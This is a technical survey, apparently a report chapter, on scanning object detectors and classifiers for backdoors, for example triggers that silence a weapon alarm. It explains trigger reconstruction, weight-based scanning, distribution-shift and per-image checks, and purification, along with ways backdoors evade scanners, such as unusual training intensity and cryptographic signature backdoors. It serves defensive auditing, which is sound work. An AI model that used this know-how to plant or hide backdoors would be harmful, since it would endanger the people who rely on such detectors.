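An object detector examines thousands of candidate boxes in each picture and reports only a few. SSD, a common design, computes 8,732 and reports about eight on typical photographs. To hide a gun, a trigger has to suppress every box in which the detector would otherwise report it. A simple extension of Neural Cleanse would average the loss over all the boxes near the gun, with "background" as the target class.

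*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) showed why this fails. In one model with a disappearance backdoor, 85% of the boxes around the object already had high confidence in "background" without the trigger, which affected only the other 15%. The average loss can therefore be low while the model still detects the object. In another backdoored model, the loss fell below 0.1 even though the patch hid none of the objects.

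For example, suppose there are 100 boxes around a gun. The detector assigns a background probability of 1 to 99 of them, so their loss is zero, and only 0.001 to the last one. The loss for that box is −ln(0.001), or 6.9, so the average over all 100 is 0.069. The search appears to have almost succeeded, but the detector still reports a gun with 99.9% confidence.

Django gives the boxes different weights. The loss for each box is

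−IoU × g(p) × log(p)

where IoU is again the box's overlap with the real object, p is the probability that the box assigns to the target class, and g is a bell-shaped curve. Boxes that fit the object well and have begun to change count most. Boxes that have already switched to the target count less, so they no longer drown out the rest. The search adjusts the centre and width of the curve as it proceeds.

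Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 TrojAI models, of which 34 had disappearance backdoors and 34 had backdoors that changed an object's label. For both kinds of backdoor together, Django's AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.00, depending on the type of detector and its training images. Scanners adapted from image classification averaged about 0.59. In a smaller test on three types of detector, Django's AUROC was between 0.875 and 1.00 with the special weighting and 0.75 for each type without it.

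### How ODSCAN works

*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a second scanner from much of the same team. Like *BadDet+*, it treats an object's disappearance as a change of label from a victim class, such as "handgun", to background. The appearance of a false object is the reverse change, so one search method can handle most types of attack.

ODSCAN first chooses which pairs of victim and target to search. It stamps random patches on or near objects of each class and records which other classes gain the highest scores. A backdoored model tends to give the attacker's target a higher score even when the patch only vaguely resembles the trigger. ODSCAN keeps the five highest-scoring pairs. In a test on 12 models with disappearance backdoors, the top five included the correct pair for all 12 models, but the top two included it for only ten. Without this step, a scan took about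 19 times as long. An auditor looking only for backdoors that silence alarms may be able to skip this step. If the airport's detector reports only handguns, knives and explosives, only three pairs have background as the target, so the auditor can search them all.

The scanner then reconstructs a patch for each pair. During a warm-up it tries to change all the boxes near the victim object, and then it gives more weight to those that score highest for the target class. It works on the detector's raw boxes, before the final filtering step, because that step makes yes-or-no choices that the search can't use to work out how to improve the patch. Because some backdoors respond only to a precise shape, the search also adjusts the outline of the patch, which must be a polygon inside a small square. Without the polygon step, ODSCAN found six of 12 backdoored models instead of 11.

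Finally, ODSCAN flags the model only if the patch works on at least 60% of the images and the average confidence in the target class is at least 0.8. Cheng, Shen and colleagues chose these limits using TrojAI models known to be clean or backdoored. The reconstructed patches worked on about 85% of images in backdoored models and 42% in clean ones. In a test with 12 models of each kind, removing the confidence check raised the number of clean models wrongly flagged from one to four, but also let the scanner find the one backdoor it had missed.

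The scan found 11 of 12 backdoors when the search square was 6% as wide as the picture, but only five when it was 12% as wide and three when it was 25% as wide. The triggers were usually 5% to 10% of the picture's width. The auditor should therefore repeat the scan with several sizes, based on what a smuggler could pack, and should expect more false flags as the number of searches grows. The polygon search missed a trigger spread across the whole picture, but the scanner found it once the team removed the polygon restriction.

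### Results for disappearance triggers

Reese and colleagues' *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.94 for ODSCAN and 0.61 for the earlier methods, and describes an evaluation on 594 models. The rows of the detailed comparison behind these averages add up to only 265 models. ODSCAN judged 251 of these correctly, finding 123 of 129 backdoored models and wrongly flagging eight of 136 clean ones. The earlier scanners did poorly even though the team chose the best threshold for each.

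The average combines four types of backdoor. A separate count gives the results for each.

| Effect of the trigger | Backdoored models found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An object disappears | 44 of 47 | 93.6% |
| An object gets a wrong label | 50 of 52 | 96.2% |
| The trigger itself appears as an object | 14 of 16 | 87.5% |
| A box moves away from its object | 15 of 15 | 100% |

So disappearance backdoors were about as easy to find as the others. But with only 47 models, the share that ODSCAN misses could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%.

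TrojAI also ran ODSCAN on hidden test models, which is fairer because the team could not tune the scanner's limits on them. ODSCAN came second in one round, with an AUROC of 0.951 against the winner's 0.963, and first in a harder round, with 0.926 against the runner-up's 0.763. A scan in the harder round took about seven minutes on average, compared with about 50 hours per model for earlier scanners.

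These models mostly had small polygon triggers placed on or near the object. Reese and colleagues argue that most triggers for object detectors are patches because other kinds are hard to use in the real world. The airport's specification also includes combinations of objects and unusual angles of the weapon, which need no patch. ODSCAN found 39 of 40 backdoors triggered by two ordinary objects appearing together, but those triggers changed labels or added objects and did not make any disappear.

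ODSCAN did much worse on different models. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* reports that it failed on attacks that affect the whole scene and had a mean AUROC of only 0.58 across 18 other settings, including Chan and colleagues' disappearance attack. That paper proposes a competing scanner, so its authors had less reason to make ODSCAN perform well. Even so, the airport should not assume that the 94% detection rate on TrojAI models applies to its own detector. Before relying on a clean result, the auditor should plant a disappearance backdoor in a similar detector and check that the scanner finds it.

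### A patch does not prove tampering

Some patches also change the output of clean models, so the patch a scanner finds may be a natural trojan. Cheng, Shen and colleagues show a patch that made one traffic sign look like another to a detector on 60% of images. The two signs were already similar, and the patch covered part of the difference. This patch changed a label, but a patch could similarly hide a weapon by covering the barrel of a gun or the edge of a knife.

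The confidence check cannot remove all such cases. It is based on five patches from backdoored detectors, with average confidence above 0.95, and five from clean ones, with an average of about 0.8. Because the limit is also 0.8, some clean patches can pass, and the success rate has to exclude them. But natural trojans can also exceed the 60% limit on success rate, as Tao and colleagues' patch for a normally trained image network did.

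The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. About half of the models in the comparison had one. Nobody knows the share among detectors on the market, but if it were one in 100, a scanner with the same error rates would flag about six clean detectors for every backdoored one. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary classification errors often looked like trojans, which suggests that an auditor should expect false flags in practice.

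To check whether the weapon disappears simply because something covers it, the auditor can replace the patch with a plain grey one of the same size and shape, in the same position, or move the patch beside the weapon. If the airport can borrow a detector from another vendor, the auditor can try the patch on that as well.

| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The patch fails on new hazards | The search fitted it to the images it used |
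| A plain patch hides the weapon equally well | The patch covers the weapon |
| The patch also works on another vendor's detector | A natural weakness that both models share |
| The patch works beside the weapon, on most new hazards, and only on this detector | A planted trigger or a natural trojan |

Finding the same pattern in the training images, particularly on weapons labelled harmless, would be stronger evidence of tampering. Without those images, the auditor can report how many weapons the patch hides, in which positions and at what threshold, but not who or what caused the weakness.

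The airport also needs to know whether a smuggler could use the patch. The search can produce a pixel pattern that no real object would create in an X-ray image, so the auditor should try to build an object that produces a similar image, put it in a bag with a weapon, and scan the bag at several angles. If the alarm stays silent, a smuggler could use the same object. If the alarm sounds, a different object may still work, because the recovered patch may only roughly match the real trigger.

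## Scanning the model by its weights and its behaviour on clean inputs

Trigger reconstruction can find only the kind of trigger it searches for. Other scanners examine the model without searching for a trigger. Some compare the model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, with those of models known to be clean or backdoored. Others run the model on ordinary inputs and look for side effects of a backdoor.

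Much of the evidence about scanning weights comes from TrojAI, which ran its tests as a series of contests. Reese and colleagues describe how, in most of these contests, the testers published some models with labels so that research teams could build scanners. They kept the rest on government computers, where the teams' software had to judge them without human help. A buyer who receives a finished model from a vendor also has to judge it without a label, but has no labelled models from the same source to study.

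### A classifier that judges models

A weight scanner is a classifier that predicts from a model's weights whether the model has a backdoor. To train one, the auditor collects clean and backdoored reference models of the same design as the suspect and calculates statistics from each model's weights, which can be as simple as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer. The scanner never runs the suspect model, so the auditor doesn't need example hazards or any knowledge of what the inputs mean. Scanning is also fast. One TrojAI team scanned all the models in a malware contest in 9 to 12 minutes.

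It is less clear why the method works. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that in one set of TrojAI image models, the average size of the weights was no better than chance at separating clean models from backdoored ones. But a classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately judged 64% of unseen models correctly. The weights therefore contain some trace of the backdoor, but not the overall increase in size that one might expect in a model that has to react strongly to a small trigger. A drawback for auditors is that a warning based on weights doesn't give them a trigger patch to test on a gun.

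Their own scanner uses individual weights:

1. Scale each layer's weights to the same spread. If the models were all adapted from one public model, subtract that model's weights.
2. Keep the 25 groups of weights that best separate the clean reference models from the backdoored ones.
3. Within those groups, keep the 1,000 single weights that best separate them.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each of the 1,000 weights a coefficient and turns the weighted sum into a probability.

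If T is the list of 1,000 weights, and the coefficients w and the constant b come from the fit, then

P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

With the same settings throughout, this scanner had an AUROC of at least 0.89 in five of six TrojAI contests. In the sixth, its AUROC was 0.52, little better than chance.

### When the reference models resemble the suspect

The units in a network's hidden layer can be in any order without changing what the network computes, so weight number 5,000 may have different functions in different models. Weights can be compared one by one across models adapted from the same public model, which mostly keep its order, but not across models trained from scratch. To compare models trained from scratch, Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each group by size, which discards their positions. The table shows the AUROC for these models.

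| Task | Original order | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

For three designs adapted from public models, sorting lowered the AUROC from 0.96–1.00 to 0.80–0.94. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the vendor started training from a public model.

The scanner generally needed about 50 reference models of each design. In a contest that had only about 23 reference models for each combination of task and design, many of the classifiers did poorly.

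The reference models also have to contain backdoors similar to those in the models being scanned. In the contest where the scanner failed, the models were object detectors, and the hidden test models had different triggers from the published ones. The winner used trigger reconstruction and had an AUROC of 0.93, which matches ODSCAN's result in the harder of its two contests. However, the scanner can still work on a new type of trigger. In a smaller experiment on pictures of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained it on one type of trigger and tested it on another, and the AUROC with sorted weights was between 0.83 and 1.00.

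Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoor is also harder to see in a large model with a simple task, because it can be spread thinly among the many weights the model hardly needs. The changes have to be more visible in a small model that is barely large enough for its task.

For the airport, the main obstacle is building the reference set. The auditor would need enough labelled X-rays to train around 50 baggage detectors of the vendor's exact design, about half of them with disappearance backdoors. If the vendor had adapted a public detector, the auditor could start from the same one, which would reduce the training needed and keep the weights aligned.

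### TrojAI's malware detectors

Three TrojAI contests tested scanners on models that detect malicious PDF documents, malicious Android apps and botnet traffic. In all three, the testers used clean-label poisoning to make the models classify malware with the trigger as harmless. Few other large tests of scanners cover alarm-suppressing backdoors outside image recognition.

| | PDF documents | Android apps | Network traffic |
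|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the model | 135 measurements of the file | Yes-or-no features of the app | The first 784 bytes of a session, as a small picture |
| What the trigger could change | 3 to 30 influential measurements | Hardware and permission entries | Message content, but not packet headers |
| Average size of a model | 0.2 MB | 8 MB | 61 MB |
| Published reference models | 120 | 120 | 48 |
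| AUROC of one team's weight scanner | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The results in the last row were labelled only "malware detection" I, II and III, and are matched to the three columns by contest date.

The testers wanted the Android contest to be difficult, so they first tried existing scanners on their models. The best of these had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against the hardest attack, which differed from the others in how it chose the trigger's features and values. The weight scanner later scored 0.99 across all the attacks together. Because AUROC is an average over the backdoored models, that score limits how badly the scanner could have done on the hardest attack. If that attack accounted for a tenth of the backdoored models, the scanner's AUROC on it must have been at least 0.90, even if the scanner was perfect on the rest.

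The choice of numbers to extract from the weights greatly affects detection. On the PDF models, a second team reached an AUROC of 0.67 with summaries of each layer, 0.80 with the raw weights, and 0.91 with gradients, which measure how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly.

Possible causes of the weaker result on network traffic include the much larger size of those models and the smaller number the team had to learn from. The result is also imprecise. If it comes from the contest's 48 hidden test models, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.87. The scanner's probabilities were worse than its ranking. Its cross-entropy, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model. An auditor should not read "95%" from such a scanner as a 95% chance of a backdoor.

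All these test backdoors were meant to hide any malware that carried the trigger. Yang and colleagues built a backdoor that hides only one malware family, and it escaped MNTD, a scanner that also learns from reference models but uses their outputs instead of their weights. The TrojAI scores may therefore overstate how well scanners detect a backdoor meant to protect only one malware family.

### Backdoors trained too little or too much

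A scanner that learns from example models can fail if the attacker trains the suspect model differently from the examples. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested this on models that classify film reviews or recognise hate speech. They compared ordinary training with a "conservative" version, which used less poisoned data and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked, and an "aggressive" version, which kept training long after that point. They tested one weight scanner, built from 100 reference models, and two scanners that reconstruct triggers.

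In one case on the hate-speech models, changing the training intensity reduced the weight scanner's detection rate for backdoored models from 100% to 0%. The models' accuracy on clean text stayed at 94% or 95%, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference. The results do not separate backdoors that let hateful text pass from those that flag harmless text, so they are evidence about scanners in general rather than about silenced alarms.

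Aggressive training moved the weights much further than ordinary training did, so the backdoored models no longer resembled any of the reference models. It also made one backdoor respond so narrowly to its exact trigger that a search near the trigger had almost nothing to guide it. With conservative training, the search could be guided towards the trigger, but the trigger had a weaker effect, so the scanner was less likely to identify it as a trigger. Aggressive and conservative training each made backdoors harder to find in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and scanner.

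Yan and colleagues suggest training the reference models at several intensities, but did not test whether this helps. An auditor who builds a weight scanner should at least try it on a few backdoored models, some trained for much longer than the reference models and some for much less time. This matters most when the vendor is the suspect, because the vendor decides how long to train.

### Comparing a detector's raw predictions with its training data

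*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* presents DistScan, which checks an object detector for backdoors using its candidate boxes from before the final filtering step. In a clean detector, the mix of classes among these boxes is close to the mix in the training data, but a backdoor shifts it, even on images without the trigger.

The scan has four steps:

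1. Run the detector on clean pictures and collect the raw boxes with a confidence of at least 0.0005.
2. Count the boxes in each class and convert the counts to shares, P.
3. Convert the number of training objects in each class to shares, Q.
4. Measure how far P is from Q, and flag the model if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With M as the average of P and Q, it is

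JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P × ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q × ln(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the classes. The divergence is 0 when the two mixes are identical and at most 0.69. Suppose the airport detector's training data contained 20% handguns, 50% knives and 30% explosives. If the raw boxes were 10% handguns, 55% knives and 35% explosives, the divergence would be about 0.010. A shift a tenth as large, to 19%, 50.5% and 30.5%, would give only about 0.0001. The measure therefore plays down the small differences that any clean model is likely to show.

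DistScan needs the class counts from the training data, but it doesn't need weights, reference models or a guess about the trigger. At the airport, the counts would come from the vendor, who is the suspect. A dishonest vendor could run the same scan, see the detector's actual class mix, and report counts that match it. The auditor should therefore check the counts against the training labels or provenance records with fingerprints.

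The scan cannot test a detector that has only one class, such as "prohibited item". Both mixes are always 100%, so the divergence is always zero and every such detector passes. The Neural Cleanse outlier test fails in a similar way on two-class models. The scan can work with a few classes, but a backdoor that removed the same proportion of raw boxes from every class would leave the mix unchanged.

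### Disappearance and insertion side by side

The DistScan paper tested 288 detectors, covering two designs, YOLOv5 and the two-stage Faster R-CNN, and two collections of photographs, with 20 and 80 classes. Each combination of design and collection had 18 clean models and 18 with each of three backdoors. The backdoors' triggers made objects throughout the scene disappear, filled the scene with false objects, or gave every object a wrong label. DistScan's accuracy averaged 96.99% over the 12 comparisons.

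The paper compared DistScan with ODSCAN and with MIA, which scans only two-stage detectors. MIA checks whether the stage that proposes regions and the stage that labels the objects disagree unusually often. The table shows how many backdoored models each scanner caught out of the 18 in each group.

| Detector and collection | DistScan, disappearance | DistScan, insertion | MIA, disappearance | MIA, insertion | ODSCAN, either |
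|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, 20 classes | 18 | 18 | – | – | 0 |
| YOLOv5, 80 classes | 18 | 18 | – | – | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, 20 classes | 18 | 17 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, 80 classes | 16 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Share caught | 97% | 94% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

DistScan caught disappearance backdoors at least as often as insertion backdoors in every row, which suggests that backdoors that suppress alarms are not generally harder to scan for. The difference of two models out of 72 is too small to show that they are easier. ODSCAN's detection of 94% of disappearance backdoors in TrojAI models also supports this. Suppressed alarms are harder to notice in operation, but a scanner examines the model directly and does not have to wait for somebody to notice a missing alarm.

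MIA's AUROC on the models with the insertion backdoor was 0.00, which means that it ranked every backdoored model as less suspicious than every clean one. The backdoor did leave a trace in these models that perfectly separated the two groups, but an auditor who followed MIA's instructions would have taken that trace as a sign that a model was clean.

### How much the DistScan results support

For every scanner, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the models being tested. An auditor has to set the threshold before knowing which models are backdoored, and should expect more errors. The thresholds also seem to have differed between attacks. With YOLOv5 and 80 classes, DistScan flagged one of the 18 clean models in the disappearance comparison and none in the insertion comparison, although both used the same clean models. An auditor wouldn't know which attack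 to choose a threshold for.

AUROC avoids this problem because it does not depend on a threshold. DistScan's AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 for disappearance and from 0.91 to 1.00 for insertion, so the main finding still holds.

Accuracy also depends on other settings. For Faster R-CNN, the researchers used cropped pictures of single objects. With whole pictures, average accuracy fell from about 96% to 68%. On the larger collection, raising the minimum confidence from 0.0005 to 0.001 had a similar effect. They compared these settings on the same 288 models, so a detector of another design might need different ones, and the auditor would have no obvious way to find them.

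The groups are also small. Catching 18 out of 18 shows with 95% confidence only that the true catch rate is above about 85%, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. Likewise, with no false flags among 18 clean models, the true false-flag rate could still be as high as about 15%. Pooling the four disappearance groups gives 70 out of 72 and a lower limit of about 91%, but that limit applies only to a mixture of detectors like the one in the test.

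A smuggler's backdoor would probably be less drastic than the ones in this test. The researchers kept only backdoored models whose mean average precision fell below 0.05 when the trigger was present, so detection had almost completely failed. A trigger that hides one gun but nothing else in the scene may shift the raw predictions less. In the 18 other settings where ODSCAN did poorly, which include single-object disappearance, the average AUROC was 0.87 for DistScan and 0.73 for MIA. These averages mix several attacks, so they do not give a catch rate for single-object disappearance. However, the paper reports that this attack made the detector predict the targeted classes less often on clean pictures, which is the kind of shift DistScan measures.

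A clean detector's mix of raw predictions might also shift if an honest vendor gave rare explosives extra weight in training, and the scan could not tell this shift from a backdoor. The test did not cover this case, because its clean models differed only in learning rate, batch size and random starting point. Before relying on DistScan, the airport's auditor should train a few clean detectors with adjustments like this and see whether it flags them.

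### Certified detection

None of these scanners comes with a guarantee. *CBD*, by Xiang, Xiong and Li, describes a scanner for picture classifiers that does, provided the backdoor meets certain conditions. It relies on the fact that a practical trigger has to keep working when the picture is slightly noisy. If the trigger also changes the picture only slightly, some noisy versions of a clean picture will be close enough to the triggered one that the classifier gives them the attacker's answer.

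The scanner works as follows:

1. Choose one picture from each class that the model classifies correctly.
2. Add random noise to each picture 1,024 times, and record how often the model gives each answer.
3. Average these shares over the pictures, and take the largest. This is the local dominant probability, or LDP.
4. Train up to 100 clean models on a small set of trusted pictures, calculate their LDPs, and flag the suspect if its LDP is higher than at least 95 of the 100.

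In a backdoored model, noise pushes pictures of every class towards the attacker's chosen answer, so the LDP rises. The scanner is certain to flag the model if

size of the trigger < σ × [Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, s is the LDP limit set by the clean models, and π is the share of noisy triggered pictures that still get the attacker's answer, for the class where this share is lowest. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The trigger's size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes it makes to pixel values.

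With σ = 1, s = 0.6 and π = 0.98, the limit is −0.25 + 2.05, or 1.8. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning four grey-scale pixels from black to white is a change of size 2, which is too large for the guarantee. The scanner may still catch a trigger above the limit, but this is not guaranteed. The next table shows both figures for a square patch, with 20 backdoored models for each type of picture.

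| Pictures | Caught | Guaranteed to be caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 90% | 15% | 0% |
| House numbers | 95% | 65% | 0% |
| Everyday photographs | 75% | 25% | 25% |

These results use an option that ignores the highest 20% of the clean models' LDPs. This makes the scanner more sensitive but raises the limit on false flags. With many clean models, that limit approaches 24% instead of 5%. For faint random patterns spread over the picture, the guarantee was much stronger, covering 84% to 98% of attacks on the same three types of picture.

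The guarantee assumes a single trigger and a single target class, and that the trigger works on pictures of every class. It would not cover a trigger that hides only explosives, because π would be low for the other weapons. The limit may also be lower for alarm classifiers. Noise can hide a weapon, so even clean models may label most noisy pictures "harmless", which raises s. If s rose to 0.95 in the example, the limit would fall from 1.8 to 0.4.

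Within those conditions, a certified scan lets the auditor state that the model has no backdoor whose trigger is below a certain size and survives a certain amount of noise, not just that the scanner found none. This is not yet possible for baggage detectors, because the method only covers classifiers and a smuggler's trigger would change far more than a few pixels.

### Backdoors that no practical scanner can find

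*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, proves that there are some backdoors no efficient scanner can detect. It gives separate results for auditors with different access to the model.

One result shows that a vendor can hide a backdoor from an auditor who can only run the model. The vendor takes an ordinary classifier and adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. When one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer. To find even one input on which this model differs from the original classifier, the auditor would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption everyday internet security also depends on. An auditor who can look inside the model could still notice the check.

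A stronger result covers an auditor who has the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, in which the trainer draws a large set of random features and fits only the final layer. A dishonest trainer draws the features from a distribution with a secret pattern. To distinguish them from honest random features, the auditor would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The paper proves a similar result for networks with one random hidden layer, under a different assumption. The theorem does not extend to deep networks trained in every layer, such as the airport's detector, so it does not show that a backdoor there would be undetectable. If the assumptions hold, it does rule out a scanner that works on every kind of model.

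Both constructions require control of the training, so a dishonest vendor could use them but a data supplier could not. The signature backdoor also depends on exact input values, and slight noise breaks the signature. This proof therefore does not contradict the guarantee for triggers that survive noise. A smuggler could hardly arrange objects in a bag precisely enough for the X-ray machine to record a valid signature, but a malware author chooses every byte of the file, so a classifier that reads raw bytes is more exposed.

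## Guarding or repairing a model that cannot be cleared

If the airport's auditor finishes scanning the detector and can neither clear it nor prove that it has a backdoor, the airport still has to screen bags. It can check each image for signs of a trigger, alter the detector's parameters to weaken any backdoor, or run a second detector alongside the first.

A scan such as DistScan tests the whole model using clean images. Checking each image the model receives has an advantage over this because an attacker has to present the trigger to use the backdoor, so the trigger will be in one of the images checked. But the check has to run on every bag, and the airport doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

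### Why blending does not reveal a silenced alarm

STRIP, a method from 2019, tests whether the model's answer is suspiciously stable. The operator blends the incoming picture with several clean ones and runs the model on each blend. An ordinary picture should get varied answers, because the other pictures compete with it. A picture with a trigger should keep getting the attacker's answer. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, explain that STRIP flags a picture if the entropy of these answers is abnormally low. Entropy measures how undecided the model is:

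H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to a class, and the sum runs over all classes. The entropy is 3.3 bits when the model gives ten classes equal probability, and 0 when it gives one class a probability of 1.

The method relies on a clean picture getting different answers when it is blended with other pictures, but an alarm classifier gives almost every input the same answer. If the airport blends a harmless bag with other harmless bags, a clean detector stays silent on every blend. If the alarm probability is 1% for each blend, the entropy is 0.08 bits. A bag with a gun and a working trigger also stays silent on every blend, so its entropy is about the same. An operator who flagged steady silence would flag nearly every bag. A trigger that causes false alarms would be much easier to spot, because a steady alarm is unusual.

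STRIP has a more basic problem with object detectors. It measures how stable the prediction for an object is, so it has nothing to measure when the backdoor makes the detector miss the object.

In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared STRIP with their own method, TRACE, on three types of backdoored detector, including one whose backdoor created false objects, or "ghosts", and one whose backdoor made real objects vanish. The table shows how well each method separated pictures with the trigger from clean ones, measured by AUROC on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

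| Detector | STRIP, ghosts | STRIP, vanished objects | TRACE, ghosts | TRACE, vanished objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 0.729 | 0.503 | 0.913 | 0.880 |
| DETR | 0.649 | 0.536 | 0.825 | 0.857 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.636 | 0.546 | 0.770 | 0.856 |

STRIP was better than chance on ghosts but close to chance on vanished objects. The pattern was the same for YOLO and DETR on a second collection, with an AUROC of about 0.66 for ghosts and 0.45 to 0.47 for vanished objects. Even STRIP's 0.729 on ghosts is a poor result. Detector Cleanse, a similar check designed for object detectors, did slightly better on vanished objects than on ghosts (0.692 and 0.650 with YOLO), but Zhang and colleagues point out that it assumes the operator knows the details of the attack.

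STRIP also struggles with source-conditional backdoors. Xian and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.0 on small photographs for a simple patch that works on any picture, but only 0.68 for a source-conditional trigger. On traffic signs, the figures were 0.99 and 0.51. A source-conditional trigger works only if the model also recognises the right kind of object. Blending the image with others can prevent that recognition, so the model's answer may change. A trigger that hides only explosives might escape STRIP for the same reason.

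The airport could reverse the test by blending the image of each bag with pictures of weapons. Most of the blended images should raise the alarm, but one with a silencing trigger may not. This resembles seeding known hazards, except that it checks each bag instead of measuring recall.

### Moving a known object across the picture

TRACE checks for vanished objects in a similar way. It needs only the detector's output, not its parameters or training data, and it combines two tests.

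TRACE tests for ghosts by blending the picture with a series of different backgrounds. Detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in a real object varies with the background, while their confidence in a ghost hardly changes because the trigger alone produces the ghost. For one trigger, the variance in confidence over 50 backgrounds was only 0.008. Confidence is just as stable for some real objects that always look alike, such as stop signs, so TRACE compares the most stable objects with reference pictures and ignores those that match.

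The test for vanished objects uses the same stability. It pastes a small stop sign at many positions in the picture. In a clean picture, the detector recognises the sign almost everywhere. If the picture contains a trigger that makes objects vanish, the detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply near the trigger and recovers when the sign covers the trigger. Covering the trigger can also make the hidden object reappear. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern the "Island Effect". The operator only has to notice that the detector has trouble with an object known to be there, rather than that something is missing.

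The two tests combine into one score:

score = σ(V_sign) − σ(V_background)

V_sign measures how much the detector's output varies as the sign moves, and V_background is the smallest variance of any object's confidence as the background changes. The function σ keeps each term between 0 and 1. A high score suggests a trigger.

With DETR and Faster R-CNN, TRACE was better at finding vanished objects than ghosts, so a check designed for missing detections need not be weaker than one for false detections. It did best against a trigger that makes the detector miss every object in the scene, with an AUROC of 0.968 for YOLO and 0.944 for Faster R-CNN. The AUROC fell to 0.817 and 0.750 when a combination of two ordinary objects made things vanish, and the airport's specification includes such combinations. Attackers can weaken the check by training a backdoor to evade TRACE, but this also makes their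 attack less reliable.

The recommended settings use 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasting, or about 80 runs of the detector for each picture. The airport would also have to replace the stop sign with a weapon that its detector recognises in any position. A dense laptop would also lower the detector's confidence, so the airport would have to measure how often clean bags look suspicious. A projected handgun would not reveal a trigger that hides only explosives, so the test would need one weapon of each kind.

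### Limiting the number of false flags

An AUROC does not tell the airport how many clean bags a check will flag. Xian and colleagues describe a way to set the threshold that limits this number and works with almost any score. The operator calculates the score for n clean inputs and sets the threshold at the quantile

1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where α is the highest acceptable false-flag rate and δ is the chance that the true rate is higher. With 1,000 clean bags and both values at 5%, the square root is 0.043, so the threshold is at the 99.3rd percentile. The airport can then be 95% confident that the check will flag no more than 5% of clean bags. For a limit of 1%, it would need more than 18,400 clean bags.

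A limit of 5% still allows about 50,000 flagged bags a year. The guarantee also assumes that future bags resemble the ones used to set the threshold, which they may not in the holiday season. It does not cover how many triggered bags the check will catch. Xian and colleagues' own score, which measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of clean inputs, had an AUROC of 0.92 on the source-conditional trigger in photographs but only 0.71 in traffic signs.

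### Purifying the picture

The airport can open a flagged bag, but a driverless car can't discard its view of the road. *ODPure* therefore tries to remove the trigger's effect and keep the detector working. It has four steps:

1. Make 45 damaged copies of the picture, using 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur and snow, at three strengths.
2. Repair each copy with an image-generation model trained to restore pictures.
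3. Run the detector on every repaired copy.
4. Group boxes that have the same label and nearly the same position. Discard groups of fewer than about ten boxes, and keep the most confident box from each of the others.

A trigger may survive one type of damage but is less likely to survive most types. Real objects should reappear in many of the repaired copies.

The tests covered each attack in four settings, pairing two detectors with two collections of photographs. The table gives the range of attack success rates across these settings, before and after purification.

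| Trigger | Ghosts, before | Ghosts, after | Vanished objects, before | Vanished objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard (main test) | 65.1–99.8% | 0% | 69.3–99.9% | 18.9–28.0% |
| Picture of a toy ball | 96.8–99.8% | 6.7–29.2% | 57.7–99.5% | 17.8–35.1% |
| Plain white patch | 73.7–92.7% | 37.0–57.0% | 49.9–96.1% | 24.4–56.4% |

In the main test, purification removed every ghost but left about a fifth to a quarter of the attacks on real objects working. Mean average precision did not reveal the remaining attacks. After purification, it was higher than a clean detector's in three of the four vanishing settings and 2.2 points lower in the fourth. Operators should therefore judge purification by counting the hazards that are still hidden afterward.

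### Why a lost detection may be harder to restore

Purification can remove a ghost just by making the false box unstable. Recovering a hidden gun is harder, because the damage must disable the trigger and leave the gun recognisable in the same copy, and must do both in about ten copies. If it disables the trigger in 12 copies but the detector recognises the gun in only nine of them, the group is too small and the vote discards the gun as if it were a ghost.

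One experiment fits this explanation. On a YOLO detector, a single type of blur reduced the attack's success rate at making objects vanish from 99.9% to 34.5%. But when the researchers took the vote across all 45 damaged copies and skipped the repair step, the rate was 94.5%. Many types of damage, such as changes in contrast, hardly affected the trigger, so most vanished objects probably appeared in too few copies to pass the vote.

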